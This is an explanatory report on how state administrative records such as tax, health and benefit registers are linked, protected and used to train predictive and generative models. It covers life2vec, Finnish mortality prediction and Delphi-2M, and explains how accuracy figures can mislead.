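# State Administrative Records in Predictive and Generative Models: Accuracy, Control and Misuse

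## What are state administrative records, and how do they reach a model?

State administrative records are the data that public bodies collect when they run services such as taxation, benefits, health care and schooling. A tax office records people's earnings to work out their tax, and a hospital codes diagnoses to treat patients and account for costs. Almost everyone pays tax, attends school or sees a doctor, so the records cover nearly whole populations, often for decades. Researchers train models on them to predict illness, earnings or school results, and welfare and tax agencies have used them to choose whom to investigate. More recently, governments have begun connecting the records to language models, the systems behind chatbots.

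### What the records contain

What a record contains depends on the service that produces it. Tax records hold income by year, mostly from reports that employers and taxpayers file. Benefit records hold claims, payments and their dates, and health records hold visits, coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. England's National Pupil Database holds state-school pupils' enrolment, attainment, absences, exclusions and special educational needs. *Disparities in adolescent mental health-related National Health Service presentations in England* uses ECHILD, a research database that links those school records to hospital, mental health and social care records. A census is closer to a compulsory survey than to a by-product of a service, because the state puts questions to every household, usually once every five or ten years.

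Finland has some of the longest series. Viippola, Kuitunen and colleagues (2023), in *Data Resource Profile*, described FinRegistry, a research dataset that draws on 19 Finnish registers. It covers everyone living in the country on 1 January 2010 together with their parents, spouses, children and siblings, about 7.2 million people. Its parts begin in very different years:

| Finnish data | First year |
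|---|---|
| Cancer diagnoses | 1953 |
| Hospital and specialist care | 1969 |
| Marriages, places of residence, causes of death | 1971 |
| Social assistance | 1985 |
| Purchases of reimbursable medicines | 1995 |
| Income from work | 2005 |
| Primary care visits, vaccinations | 2011 |
| Laboratory results | 2014 |
| Intensive care | 2020 |

A Finn born in 1960 therefore appears in the hospital data from the age of nine but in the primary care data only from 51, and a model that treats the blank years as years of good health will make errors. Finnish doctors have also used three successive versions of the International Classification of Diseases over the period, so researchers have to harmonise the codes before they can count diagnoses across it.

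### What they leave out

Officials record what a service needs, so the files contain almost nothing on intentions, beliefs or private habits. Nothing in the records shows that a couple plans to have a child until a midwife or doctor records a pregnancy. The Finnish marriage data omit unmarried couples who live together. Tax records include declared income but not undeclared cash wages.

The International Journal of Population Data Science's *Could routinely collected public data help Northern Ireland tackle poverty more effectively?* summarises a review of poverty research, in which the reviewers warn that people with little contact with public services may not appear in the records at all. Someone who never claims a benefit is absent from the benefit file, however poor they are. The reviewers add that the data often reflect what institutions do. Eligibility for free school meals, a common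 stand-in for childhood poverty, does not always identify the children who are poor.

An entry for depression means that a person went to a doctor and the doctor diagnosed it. A model trained on such entries predicts whether someone will see a doctor and be diagnosed, so a group that avoids doctors will look healthier than it is.

Surveys fill some of these gaps but have large ones of their own. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) linked more than two decades of answers from the survey behind official US income and poverty statistics to administrative records. The survey's bias exceeded 40% for nearly half of the 18 measures of income and benefit receipt checked. The main cause was people not reporting benefits they had received; refusal to take part mattered less. The comparison treats the administrative record as the truth. That is reasonable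 for benefits, since the agency made the payments, but less so for off-the-books earnings, which a respondent might mention to an interviewer and leave off a tax return. Meyer and colleagues point out that surveys are the only source on attitudes, expectations, time use and drug use.

### Joining records about one person

Hospital and tax files are far more useful to a modeller when they are joined to other records. This is easy in the Nordic countries, where every resident receives a personal identity number at birth or on immigration (Sweden has issued them since 1947, Denmark since 1968). Hospitals, schools, employers and tax offices all include the number in their records, so a computer can match a hospital stay in 1972 with a pension payment in 2019, even if the person has since married, changed surname and moved. The Netherlands has a similar number, which replaced an older tax and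 social insurance number in 2007. Its national statistics office joins files using a code in place of that number.

The population register, the continuously updated list of residents, also links relatives and records dates of immigration and emigration. In Finland, researchers can use the links between parents, children and siblings to build a family tree of the whole population. The migration dates let researchers distinguish a resident who never fell ill from one who left the country.

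Where the files share no ID number, entries have to be matched by name, birth date and address. The simplest method is a rule, such as accepting a pair only if every field agrees exactly. Probabilistic methods weight each agreement by how strongly it suggests a match, so that a shared rare surname counts for more than a shared sex, and accept pairs that score above a threshold. Machine-learning methods learn the weighting from examples. *Linking Electronic Health Records for Multiple Sclerosis Research* compared all three on records with known true matches. In one of its designs, the researchers trained models on 75% of the possible pairs and tested them on the other 25%.

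Most agencies that want to join two files have no such answer key. New York City's school records share no identifier with the records of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither file covers all the city's children, since some are not on Medicaid and some do not attend public schools. In 2026 a team from the city's health department, Cornell University and Stanford University published a method for linking the two files in *Linking School and Healthcare Records* (International Journal of Population Data Science). The team took its training examples from duplicates within each file, where clerks had entered the same child twice with small differences. After cleaning the data, the researchers trained a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) on these duplicates, then ran it across the two files to pick out likely matches.

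The method matched about 71% of records, close to the team's best estimate of how far the two populations overlap, and its accuracy stayed steady across birth cohorts and demographic groups. Many of the unmatched children had no counterpart to find. Anyone using the linked records also needs to know what share of links join two different children and what share of true pairs the model missed. Wrong links and missed ones can offset each other in the total, so a match rate close to the expected overlap is good evidence that the number of links is about right, but weak evidence that any one child was linked correctly. A researcher estimating whether an asthma programme reduces school absence can tolerate some wrong links, but an official making a decision about a particular family cannot.

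Matching errors also fall unevenly. *Does the ethnicity of your name affect how your records are matched*, in the International Journal of Population Data Science, reports a study of more than 300 million public US voter records from 2016 and 2026. The researchers found people whose names had varied between entries, about 67,000 pairs of first names and 305,000 pairs of surnames, and ran the standard name-comparison methods on them. The same method gave different patterns of similarity scores for names associated with different ethnic groups. In a made-up example from the article, a method that finds 95% of the matches in the majority and 65% in a minority can still find close to 90% overall. The overall figure works out at 90% if the minority is a sixth of the population. An overall check would then not reveal that about a third of the minority's records had gone unlinked.

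An official number helps only as far as agencies maintain it. Medicaid, which covers more than 80 million people, has both a federal and a state identifier. *Algorithm for Improving Beneficiary Identifier Quality in Medicaid Administrative Data* reports that about 6% of the federal identifiers are missing, that California accounts for 28% of those gaps, and that administrators reassigned some people's identifiers in 2020. In federal countries, records are also harder to combine because different governments own the files. Australia needed a four-year pilot, described in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Creating the Life Course Dataset through partnership* (2026), to combine federal tax, welfare and employment records with health, education and housing records from state and territory governments.

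### Pseudonyms and secure environments

Names or identity numbers are needed to link records but seldom to analyse them, so data holders usually remove them after linking. Pseudonymisation means replacing the name and identity number with a code, and using the same code in all of a person's records so that they can still be matched. FinRegistry uses codes that its builders call pseudo-IDs.

When two sets of records have no common ID number, someone has to handle real names to link them. *School absence and mental health service referral* used records from a South London mental health trust linked to the National Pupil Database. The trust sent England's education department each young patient's name, birth date, postcode and a patient code to match against the pupil records. The trust doesn't need to send diagnoses for this, but a list of names from a mental health service is sensitive in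 itself. Privacy-preserving record linkage tries to avoid sending such a list. Each side scrambles its names and birth dates with a shared secret key, and a computer compares the scrambled versions. NCSES (2025), the statistical agency of the US National Science Foundation, has piloted the technique as part of the groundwork for a government-wide data-linking service.

People can still be identified from pseudonymised records. FinRegistry holds dates of birth, marriage dates, education, occupation and the coordinates of people's homes, and very few people share all of these with anyone else. A neighbour who knew these details could find a person's record. FinRegistry leaves out people whose details the state withholds for their personal safety.

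For this reason, the data generally stay in a secure research environment, a computer system where approved researchers can analyse records but can take out only checked results. In Finland, an authority called Findata reviews applications, grants fixed-term permits and delivers the pseudonymised data inside such a system. In the United States, Meyer and colleagues worked in a federal research data centre, and the Census Bureau reviewed their results before publication to ensure they disclosed nothing about individuals. These checks were developed for tables and regression results, where a reviewer can look for a cell that describes only two or three people. A trained model is also a result, but it may consist of millions of numbers that no reviewer can inspect this way.

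### Three routes into a model

The most established use is to train a predictor on individual records. The developer gives an algorithm each person's past, as a table or a sequence of events, along with an outcome from later records. The algorithm adjusts until its predictions fit those outcomes, and the developer then tests it on people whose records were not used in training. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, did this with anonymised income tax records of all American adults from 1999 to 2025, to estimate what people on job-training programmes would have earned without them. They checked the estimates against 37 randomised trials and found errors about as large as those of the trials themselves, and 60% smaller than those of the simpler formulas in earlier work. The team attributes the improvement to its larger samples and richer data. These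 errors are in a programme's average effect, which is much easier to estimate accurately than one trainee's earnings.

Developers can also use records to train generative models, which learn to produce new text or data. They can train a model from scratch on people's histories, so that it generates plausible next events in a person's life, or they can fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on the records. Either way, the records shape the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Correcting an entry in the original register afterwards does not change the weights, and removing one person's influence may require retraining the model.

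Finally, a model can use records without being trained on them. In this method, called grounding, software looks up the relevant entry or statistic when a user asks a question and adds it to the text the model works from. The register stays where it is, and the next answer reflects any correction to it. Control then depends on which records the software can fetch and for whom.

### How to measure a prediction

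Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 will go into hospital next year. The base rate, the share of the population with the outcome, is 1%. A model flags 80 of the 100, so its recall, the share of people with the outcome whom it flags, is 80%. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 who will stay out of hospital, which is 495 people. Of the 575 people flagged, 80 will go into hospital, so the model's precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is 14%.

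The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.24, much closer to the lower figure than the higher. Accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare, because this model classifies 95% of the townspeople correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly.

AUC concerns how a model ranks people, before anyone decides how high a score earns a flag. It is the probability that a random person with the outcome scores above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the model in the example gave only two scores, flagged and unflagged, and ties counted as half, its AUC would be 0.875. That figure stays the same when the outcome becomes more common, while precision and F1 change a great deal:

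| | 100 in 10,000 have the outcome | 1,000 in 10,000 have it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| People flagged | 575 | 1,250 |
| Precision | 14% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |

A developer can thus truthfully report a high AUC for a model even when most of its flags are wrong. Reported precision can also be misleadingly high, because researchers often test on samples in which half the people have the outcome. On such a sample, the same model would have a precision of 94%.

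## How does a model learn from the recorded events of a life?

Most predictions from register data start with a table that has one row per person and columns for age, last year's income, number of hospital visits and so on. The researcher chooses the columns, and the table loses most of the order in which events happened. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, a team led from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) instead treated each person's records as a kind of text and trained a model called life2vec on these texts (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024). Life2vec is a transformer, the neural network design behind language models, which learns how the items in a sequence relate to one another.

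DTU's press release *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023) mentions data on six million Danes, which is the number in the registers. The researchers kept people aged 25 to 70 who were living in Denmark at the end of 2015 and had at least 12 income records that year. This left 3.25 million people, and 70% of them were used for training. According to the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, training ran for 30 rounds of 30,000 randomly drawn people, so the model processed the records of at most 900,000 people before the team gave it any prediction task.

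### From register entries to tokens

The team joined two registers for the years 2008 to 2015. One lists every taxable payment a resident receives, with details of the job, and the other lists hospital contacts and diagnoses. They turned each entry into a short "sentence" of tokens, the units that a language model processes. In ordinary text a token is a word or part of a word, but here it is a category such as a municipality or a diagnosis. The vocabulary has 2,043 tokens, including 704 diagnoses, 359 types of job, 290 industries and 100 income bands. The researchers sorted incomes into bands so that a token could represent an amount of money, and they cut diagnosis codes to their first three characters.

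Anna, an invented example, was born in Denmark in June 1970 and works as a flight attendant. The labour register records her pay on 31 March 2011. On 18 April a hospital treats her for a broken forearm. By 30 June she is on sick leave and her income has dropped.

| Entry | Tokens | Age | Days since 1 January 2008 | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | female; born in Denmark; born 1970; born in June | – | – | A |
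| 31 March 2011 | Tårnby municipality; income level 58; travel attendant; aviation | 40 | 1,185 | B |
| 18 April 2011 | fracture of forearm; outpatient; emergency | 40 | 1,203 | C |
| 30 June 2011 | Tårnby municipality; income level 47; sick leave | 41 | 1,276 | A |

The segment letter cycles through A, B and C so that the model can separate two events on the same day. Another special token marks the end of each event. The sequence does not include Anna's name or exact salary. Her complete history would include about a hundred pay records, many with more tokens than these. The limit is 2,560 tokens per person, and the researchers dropped the earliest events for the roughly 1% who exceed it.

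The network then needs numbers to work with. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of 280 numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts. The input for "fracture of forearm" in Anna's sequence is a sum:

input = E(fracture of forearm) + α·T₁(40) + β·T₂(1,203) + γ·S(C)

Here E looks up the token's embedding and S looks up the segment letter's embedding. T₁ turns the age into 280 numbers, and T₂ does the same for the date. In each set, one number rises linearly with time and the others follow cosine waves, so the model can represent both long trends and repeating cycles. The weights α, β and γ start at zero, and training adjusts them.

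A stack of transformer layers processes the result. Each layer recalculates every token's numbers as a weighted mix of the other tokens' numbers, with more relevant tokens weighted more heavily. After several layers, the numbers for "sick leave" in Anna's sequence can reflect the fracture ten weeks earlier. Part of each layer covers only 38 neighbouring tokens, and another part covers the whole life using an approximation that needs less computation. Life2vec has 8.4 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than the billions in the language models behind chatbots.

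### Filling in blanks

Training has two stages. The first, pre-training, needs no labels from the researchers because the correct answers are already in the records. The program picks 30% of the tokens in a sequence, replaces most of them with a blank, swaps a tenth of them for random tokens and leaves another tenth unchanged. For each chosen position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the true token more probable. If the program blanks out "sick leave" in Anna's record, the fall in income and the recent fracture both help the model predict it.

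The model also has to classify each sequence of events as intact, reversed or shuffled. In 10% of cases the program moves the contents of events to other dates. In half of those cases it reverses the whole life, which would put Anna's sick leave in March and her flight attendant's pay in June, and in the rest it swaps random pairs. The model can classify the sequences correctly only if its numbers capture something about the usual order of events.

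To stop the model from memorising details, the researchers also deleted random events, shifted dates by up to five days and sometimes hid the background tokens.

The researchers next fine-tune the model for one outcome at a time, such as death within four years. They replace the parts that filled in blanks with a small new network, which combines all of a person's tokens into a single list of 280 numbers, the "person-summary", and uses it to calculate the probability of the outcome. Training on known outcomes adjusts the new network a lot and the layers below it a little, while nearly all the token embeddings stay fixed. The summary depends on the outcome being predicted, so Anna's would be quite different if the model had been trained to predict whether she would emigrate.

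### The survival test

For their main test, the researchers had the model use records up to the end of 2015 to predict which people aged 35 to 65 (given as 30 to 55 in their preprint) would die in the four years from 1 January 2016. The task is hard because few people of these ages die. The team scored the model on 100,000 people it had not trained on.

Their headline measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which summarises all four kinds of result:

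MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of people correctly flagged, TN the number correctly left unflagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. A perfect model scores 1, a coin toss about 0, and a model that gets everyone wrong −1. The hospital model in the previous section, with its 495 false alarms, would score 0.32. The Danish team used a corrected version of the score because some people emigrated or disappeared from the registers before the four years were over, and a few of them may have died.

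| Model | Corrected MCC | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.413 | 78.8% | 0.443 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.369 | 77.8% | 0.395 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.340 | 76.8% | 0.345 |
| Logistic regression | 0.149 | 63.9% | 0.201 |
| Age and sex only | 0.059 | 55.5% | 0.161 |

The recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, used the same tokens as life2vec. The team describes life2vec's score as 11% better, based on scores of 0.41 and 0.37, a difference of about 0.04. The feed-forward network and the logistic regression used only counts of each token. The feed-forward network still scored much closer to life2vec than to the model that used only age and sex.

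The scores were higher for women and for younger people, and they differed widely between people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere, possibly because the second group is small. The model also identified fewer of the deaths that happened later in the four years. When the researchers looked up deaths among people it had placed at very low risk, the nearest five were two accidents, a brain tumour, a cervical cancer and a heart attack, all of which would be hard to predict from payslips and past hospital visits.

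### What "78% accuracy" meant

The most widely quoted figure was the balanced accuracy. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that the model was more than 78% accurate at predicting mortality. Black Dot Research's *Can a new AI accurately predict human deaths?* added that half of the test group had died, a much higher rate than would be expected among middle-aged people.

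More than 95% of the 100,000 people in the sample survived, according to an FAQ that the Social Complexity Lab (2023), the research group behind the model, wrote after the press coverage. A program that predicted no deaths would therefore score above 95% on plain accuracy, so the group calculated accuracy as if the sample held 50,000 deaths and 50,000 survivors. The supplement's charts show only a few thousand deaths, so the balance came from weighting the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths the model correctly predicted and the share of survivors it correctly classified. Tossing a coin would score 50%.

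If 5% of the sample died, the published balanced accuracy and F1 score imply that life2vec flagged about 64% of the people who died, and that about a third of everyone it flagged died. The figure reported in the press also doesn't show how little the transformer improved on the recurrent network, which reached 77.8% on the same measure.

The model estimates the probability of death over the four years, not the date. The lab warns that websites offering life2vec to the public are fraudulent, because the model and its data remain inside Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office.

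### Personality, and the credit due to the data

To test whether the same pre-trained model could predict something quite unlike death, the team fine-tuned it on questionnaire answers from 9,794 people in a Danish personality study, who had rated statements about extraversion on a five-point scale. The preprint reported results for four of the statements. A referee warned, in comments published in Nature Computational Science's *Peer Review Information*, that readers might suspect the researchers of choosing items on which the model did well, and the published article covers all ten.

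The researchers scored the predictions with Cohen's quadratic kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises each error by the square of its distance from the true answer on the scale. The scores for 1,417 people were at most about 0.25. Life2vec was significantly better than the recurrent network on four of the ten statements. On a statement about making friends in new places, the recurrent network beat chance and life2vec did not. Registers evidently contain a little information about how outgoing people say they are, but too little to judge any individual by.

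That a simpler network could pick up the trace too suggests that much of the credit belongs to the registers. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, said as much, attributing a large part of the model's versatility to the dataset. Another referee raised the same possibility and asked how a model limited to health records would do. In response to the review, the team trained life2vec again on smaller versions of the data:

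| Records used | Corrected MCC |
|---|---|
| All labour and health records | 0.413 |
| Health, and labour without job, industry, sector or employment status | 0.375 |
| All labour records, no health | 0.319 |
| Labour without those details, no health | 0.278 |

Removing the job details lowered the model's score by 0.038, nearly as much as replacing the transformer with a recurrent network did. Every version includes some labour data, so the referee's question about health records alone can't be answered from the table.

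### What the model's numbers show

Sune Lehmann, the DTU professor who led the work, says in the university's press release that the prediction excites him less than the aspects of the data that make it possible. In his lecture slides, *life2vec* (Lehmann, 2025), he complains that nobody understood what was great about the paper, and tries to explain it through the way language models turn words into numbers.

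After pre-training, tokens that appear in similar circumstances have similar embeddings, so they lie close together. The 100 income levels start out as arbitrary labels, but the trained model places them in perfect order from lowest to highest, probably because most people's pay changes little from month to month and neighbouring levels keep appearing in the same careers. Birth years are also in order. Stomach cancer lies near lung and colon cancer, and a fractured wrist lies near a fractured forearm like Anna's. Some neighbours come from different official categories. The diagnostic manual lists the code for having a heart implant in a chapter about contact with health services, but the model places it among heart diseases. The token for Anna's job lies near those for travel consultants and the aviation industry, and also near tobacco shops.

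The pattern recurs across training runs. The team trained three more models on separate groups of people and compared all the distances between tokens. The correlations were about 0.66, against roughly zero for a scrambled version.

These distances do not show which events cause others. The model fills in a blank using the events before and after it, so it can recover Anna's sick leave from her fracture as easily as her fracture from her sick leave. Two tokens can end up close together because one event leads to the other, because both follow from something the registers leave out, or because clerks tend to record them together.

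The same caution applies to the team's analysis of the survival predictions. They compared the person-summaries of people with and without some attribute, such as a managerial job, and found the direction in the 280 numbers that best separates the two groups. They then measured how the predicted chance of death changes along that direction. High income and managerial work pushed the prediction towards survival, and being male or having a psychiatric diagnosis pushed it towards death. These results show what the model responds to, but not that a pay rise would lengthen anyone's life. People who fall ill often lose income before they die, so illness could explain both the low pay and the death. The preprint presents such patterns as a starting point for causal studies, which is a reasonable use.

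### Lives written out as sentences

Other teams have since applied the idea elsewhere. For example, Delphi-2M models disease histories, and a life2vec-style model competed in a Dutch contest to predict births. In *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025) dropped the invented vocabulary. They rewrote Swedish registers as ordinary sentences and gave them to language models already trained on general text.

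Their reason was that statistical offices revise the codes. When Sweden changed its industry classification in 2007, it split one code for recycling scrap metal into four, including separate codes for dismantling cars and electronic equipment. A model trained on codes cannot detect that these are related, but the words in their descriptions overlap. Life2vec avoided the problem because its data cover only eight years.

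The Swedish program looks up each code in the list for the right year and writes a short profile of the person's age, home, family, education and work. It then adds a sentence for each year in which something changed, such as a move from Halmstad to Göteborg. The registers are annual and have no health records, so a Swedish Anna's broken arm would be missing from her biography. The researchers wrote biographies for 6.99 million people from records for 2001 to 2013, trained their models on a million of them, and predicted who would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017, which about 13.6% did.

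| Method | Balanced accuracy | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word and phrase counts | 73.2% | 0.409 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), trained from scratch | 73.7% | 0.429 |
| BERT, a pre-trained language model | 73.0% | 0.461 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, a small pre-trained language model | 73.2% | 0.467 |
| Convolutional network, starting profile only | 70.0% | 0.348 |

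The last column shows precision averaged over every possible threshold for raising a flag, and random guessing would score 0.136. The pre-trained models did modestly better than the word counts on this measure and no better on balanced accuracy. Qwen's flags were correct more often than the logistic regression's (42.5% against 30.6%), but it identified fewer of the movers (58.5% against 72.1%).

The life events improved the predictions, since using the starting profile alone gave the worst results. Much of the signal is simple, though. Movers were 27 years old on average and the others 40, and 57% of movers had moved before, compared with 24% of the others. Stark and colleagues used small models, trained each one once and, for most of them, adjusted only part of the model. Their results don't show how well a much larger language model would do.

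### Generating the years to come

Life2vec can fill gaps in a life history but cannot continue one, because it needs the date of each event as input. In *Life Sequence Transformer*, Cabezas and Montorsi (2025) changed the encoding so that a model could produce both events and their timing. They used 1.65 million work histories from Italy's social security administration, covering 1990 to 2015.

In this scheme, each event starts with a token for the month it began and ends with one for its duration in months. Tokens for its type, income level, job title, industry and other details come in between. An end-of-year token moves the calendar and the person's age forward by one year. If Anna had worked in Italy, her 2011 record might be a single job starting in January and lasting 12 months, with a token for the average weeks of sick leave per month. The model learns to predict each token from those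 before it, as a chatbot's model does with words, and can then generate more tokens past the end of the record.

The model predicted the next token correctly 62% of the time when given no work history and 70% of the time when given ten years of it. Cabezas and Montorsi also tested whether the generated careers showed effects that economists have already measured. They cut off women's histories around their first maternity leave and had the model generate the rest. Over the first three years, a first child lowered earnings by an average of 25.1% in the real records and 22.6% in the generated ones. Over ten years, the losses were 11.0% and 13.4%, respectively.

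The model was less accurate in reproducing an effect created by law. Until 2017, Italian workers who lost their jobs when a firm closed could draw a special benefit for longer if they were 40 or over. Among workers within a year of their 40th birthday, those who had reached it drew the benefit for about four months longer in the real data, but only 0.2 months longer in the generated histories. Fewer than 1% of the histories include the benefit, which probably explains why the model smoothed out the jump at 40. An official who used the model to simulate a change in the age limit would get a badly wrong answer near the limit, where the change would matter most.

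One proposed use of such models is to generate "what if" careers, for instance the same woman's earnings with and without a child. A career generated without a child resembles those of women with similar records who had none. If those women differ from her in ways the records omit, such as their plans or health, the comparison will be wrong by an unknown amount. Generated careers also get worse the further they extend past the end of the data. After seven or eight years, sequences began to break the format's rules, for example with overlapping events, and only 5% were still valid after 20 years.

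### The same idea with survey data

Few countries have registers like Denmark's or Sweden's. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied the text approach to 65,606 people in a long-running German household survey. They fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter language model, on written descriptions of events such as marriages, jobs and diagnoses.

Given part of a life, LifeSentence predicted both the type of the next event and the age at which it happened in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method. The margin was much smaller for the type of event alone, 61.6% against 58.2%, so most of the advantage was in timing. Some of that timing is artificial, because the researchers recorded a retirement at 67 for anyone without an earlier one.

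The generated lives also show women's incomes falling after childbirth while men's continue to rise. Liu and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much of such patterns comes from the German data and how much from stereotypes in the language model's original training text. Life2vec avoids this ambiguity because it started from random numbers and was trained only on Danish records.

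## How much do registers add to predictions of illness and death?

Life2vec's survival test covered people aged 35 to 65, but most people die after 65. In Finland in 2020, only 13.2% of those who died were under 65. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* (Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues, 2024) used FinRegistry data on 5.4 million people to predict deaths within a year across the whole country. It compared its model with one that used only age and sex, so the difference in accuracy shows what the rest of the records add.

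### One year of deaths in Finland

The model, a recurrent neural network with 2.9 million parameters, used 8,620 variables. Ninety were fixed facts about a person, and the other 8,530 were dated records such as diagnoses, operations, medicine purchases and benefits, some from as far back as 1969. The model processed each person's records one year of age at a time.

The team trained it on 70% of the people to predict deaths in 2018, tuned it on another 10% using deaths in 2019, and tested it on the remaining 20% using deaths in 2020. They left out records from the three months before each of these years to keep information about the deaths out of the input. They also trained two simpler models on the 8,530 dated records.

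| Model | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex only | 0.897 | 103 |
| Logistic regression on the records | 0.934 | 66 |
| Boosted trees on the records | 0.938 | 62 |
| Recurrent network | 0.944 | 56 |

The last column restates the AUC as errors, meaning how often a model gives a survivor a higher risk than someone who died, per 1,000 random pairs. The age-and-sex model makes 103 errors and the network makes 56, so the registers cut errors by almost half. Compared with the age-and-sex model, logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each record, makes 37 fewer errors, boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the ones before) make 41 fewer, and the network makes 47 fewer. The simpler models used only whether each kind of record appeared anywhere in a person's history, while the network also used the timing, so its small lead may come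 as much from the extra information as from its design.

All four models have high AUCs because it is easy to rank a 25-year-old below a 90-year-old. The area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score about 0.01, was 0.223 for the network and 0.119 for the model using only age and sex. The 5% of people the network rated at highest risk accounted for 69.5% of all deaths, compared with 49.6% for the 5% chosen by age and sex alone.

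Even so, only 16.8% of the network's high-risk group died during the year, although the group's average risk was about 16 times that of the population. A health service could use such a list to decide whom to visit first, but not to conclude that any particular person on it would soon die.

The researchers also tested the network among people of the same sex and similar age, where the simple model can do no better than chance. Among people up to 60, the network's AUC was 0.822 for women and 0.769 for men. Vabalas and colleagues suggest that younger women have more contact with health care, partly because of childbirth, and so leave more information in the registers. Accuracy fell at older ages, possibly because old people's health varies so much that those close to death stand out less.

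### Suicide, and the people the model ranks less well

The network's AUC exceeded 0.8 for 45 of the 50 causes of death tested and reached 0.956 for Covid-19, which was absent from the training data. Age helps explain these results, because both the network and the age-and-sex model predicted a cause of death better the older its victims were. For dementia, whose victims died at 88 on average, the network's AUC was 0.989 and the age-and-sex model's was 0.971.

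The registers added much more for outcomes that age predicts poorly. For suicide, which occurred at an average age of 46, the AUC rose from 0.539 to 0.702. Across accidents and violence, the average gain was 0.11, which the researchers speculate may be partly due to the socioeconomic records.

An AUC of 0.702 is still far too low for picking out individuals. Suicide accounts for roughly one in a hundred Finnish deaths and kills about one resident in 10,000 each year. If a flag caught a fifth of these people and wrongly marked 5% of everyone else, then in a population of one million it would identify 20 of the 100 people who died by suicide that year and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

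The network also worked less well for disadvantaged people. Its AUC was significantly lower for people who were unmarried, had immigrated, had a mental health diagnosis or received a low pension, and lower still for people in several of these groups. Among residents over 65, the AUC was 0.824 for those with pensions of up to €246 a month and 0.874 for those with €2,463 or more. The age-and-sex model had no such gap.

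Most of the pension gap arose because the network more often gave a high risk to poorer pensioners who then survived the year. The gap remained when Vabalas and colleagues matched people by age and sex, although this removed the gap for immigrants. It also remained when they retrained the network without pension data. The number of medical records did not explain it either, since poorer pensioners had about as many as richer ones. The researchers could not find the cause, but suggest that richer pensioners may be more alike, so that those who are dying stand out more clearly.

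### How Delphi-2M predicts a thousand diseases

Delphi-2M predicts more than 1,000 diseases and death, along with when each might occur, while the Finnish network predicts one outcome. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built Delphi-2M using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but trained it from scratch.

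The researchers used data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research study of volunteers whose health service records are linked to their questionnaire answers and measurements. They represented each person as a sequence of diagnoses, with the age in days at which each first appeared. The sequence also includes sex, and bands for body mass, smoking and drinking. It leaves out later episodes of the same disease, so it doesn't show whether someone had a second heart attack.

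GPT-2 numbers the words in a text by position. Shmatko and colleagues replaced the position with the person's age, encoded in waves much as in life2vec. They also had the model produce a daily rate λ for every disease. If each disease is an alarm clock that could ring at any moment, λ is how often it tends to ring. Two useful quantities follow:

chance that disease j comes next = λⱼ ÷ (sum of all the λs)

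chance of disease j within a year = 1 − exp(−365.25 × λⱼ)

Suppose the model gives a 60-year-old man a rate of 0.00003 a day for diabetes and 0.001 a day for all possible events together. His chance of a diabetes diagnosis within a year is then about 1.1%, and the chance that diabetes is his next event is 3%. The average wait for his next event of any kind is 1,000 days.

The formulas assume that the rates stay constant until the next event, which is wrong over a long healthy stretch because risk rises with age. The researchers therefore scattered "no event" tokens through each person's record, one every five years on average, so that the model updates its rates even when the person stays healthy.

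To generate a future, a program uses each disease's rate to draw a random waiting time for it. The program adds the disease with the shortest wait to the history, the model calculates new rates, and the process repeats.

### Delphi's scores

The model predicted the next diagnosis of UK Biobank participants kept out of training with an average AUC of 0.76. Shmatko and colleagues calculated this among people of the same sex within five-year age bands, so age contributes little to it and it can't be compared directly with the Finnish 0.944. The next diagnosis often comes within weeks, from an illness that doctors are already investigating. When the model could use only records from at least ten years before the diagnosis, the average fell to 0.70.

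Delphi predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors use, and predicted death better than standard scores did. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Doctors also use this test to diagnose diabetes, so it detects the disease as it develops, while a list of past diagnoses is only indirect evidence. UK Biobank had measured HbA1c in its volunteers, but most registers hold such results only for people whose doctors ordered the test.

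Much about later illness remains uncertain even when the model has a person's records. It generated one future for each of about 63,600 people from their records up to the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the generated diagnoses matched what happened, compared with 12 to 13% when using age and sex alone. After 20 years, the model's share had dropped below 14%, little better than using age and sex.

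The model was much more accurate for whole populations. The disease rates it generated for ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real rates, including the differences between smokers and non-smokers and between heavier and lighter people. A regional health authority could use these rates to plan clinics, even though most of the individual futures the model generated are wrong.

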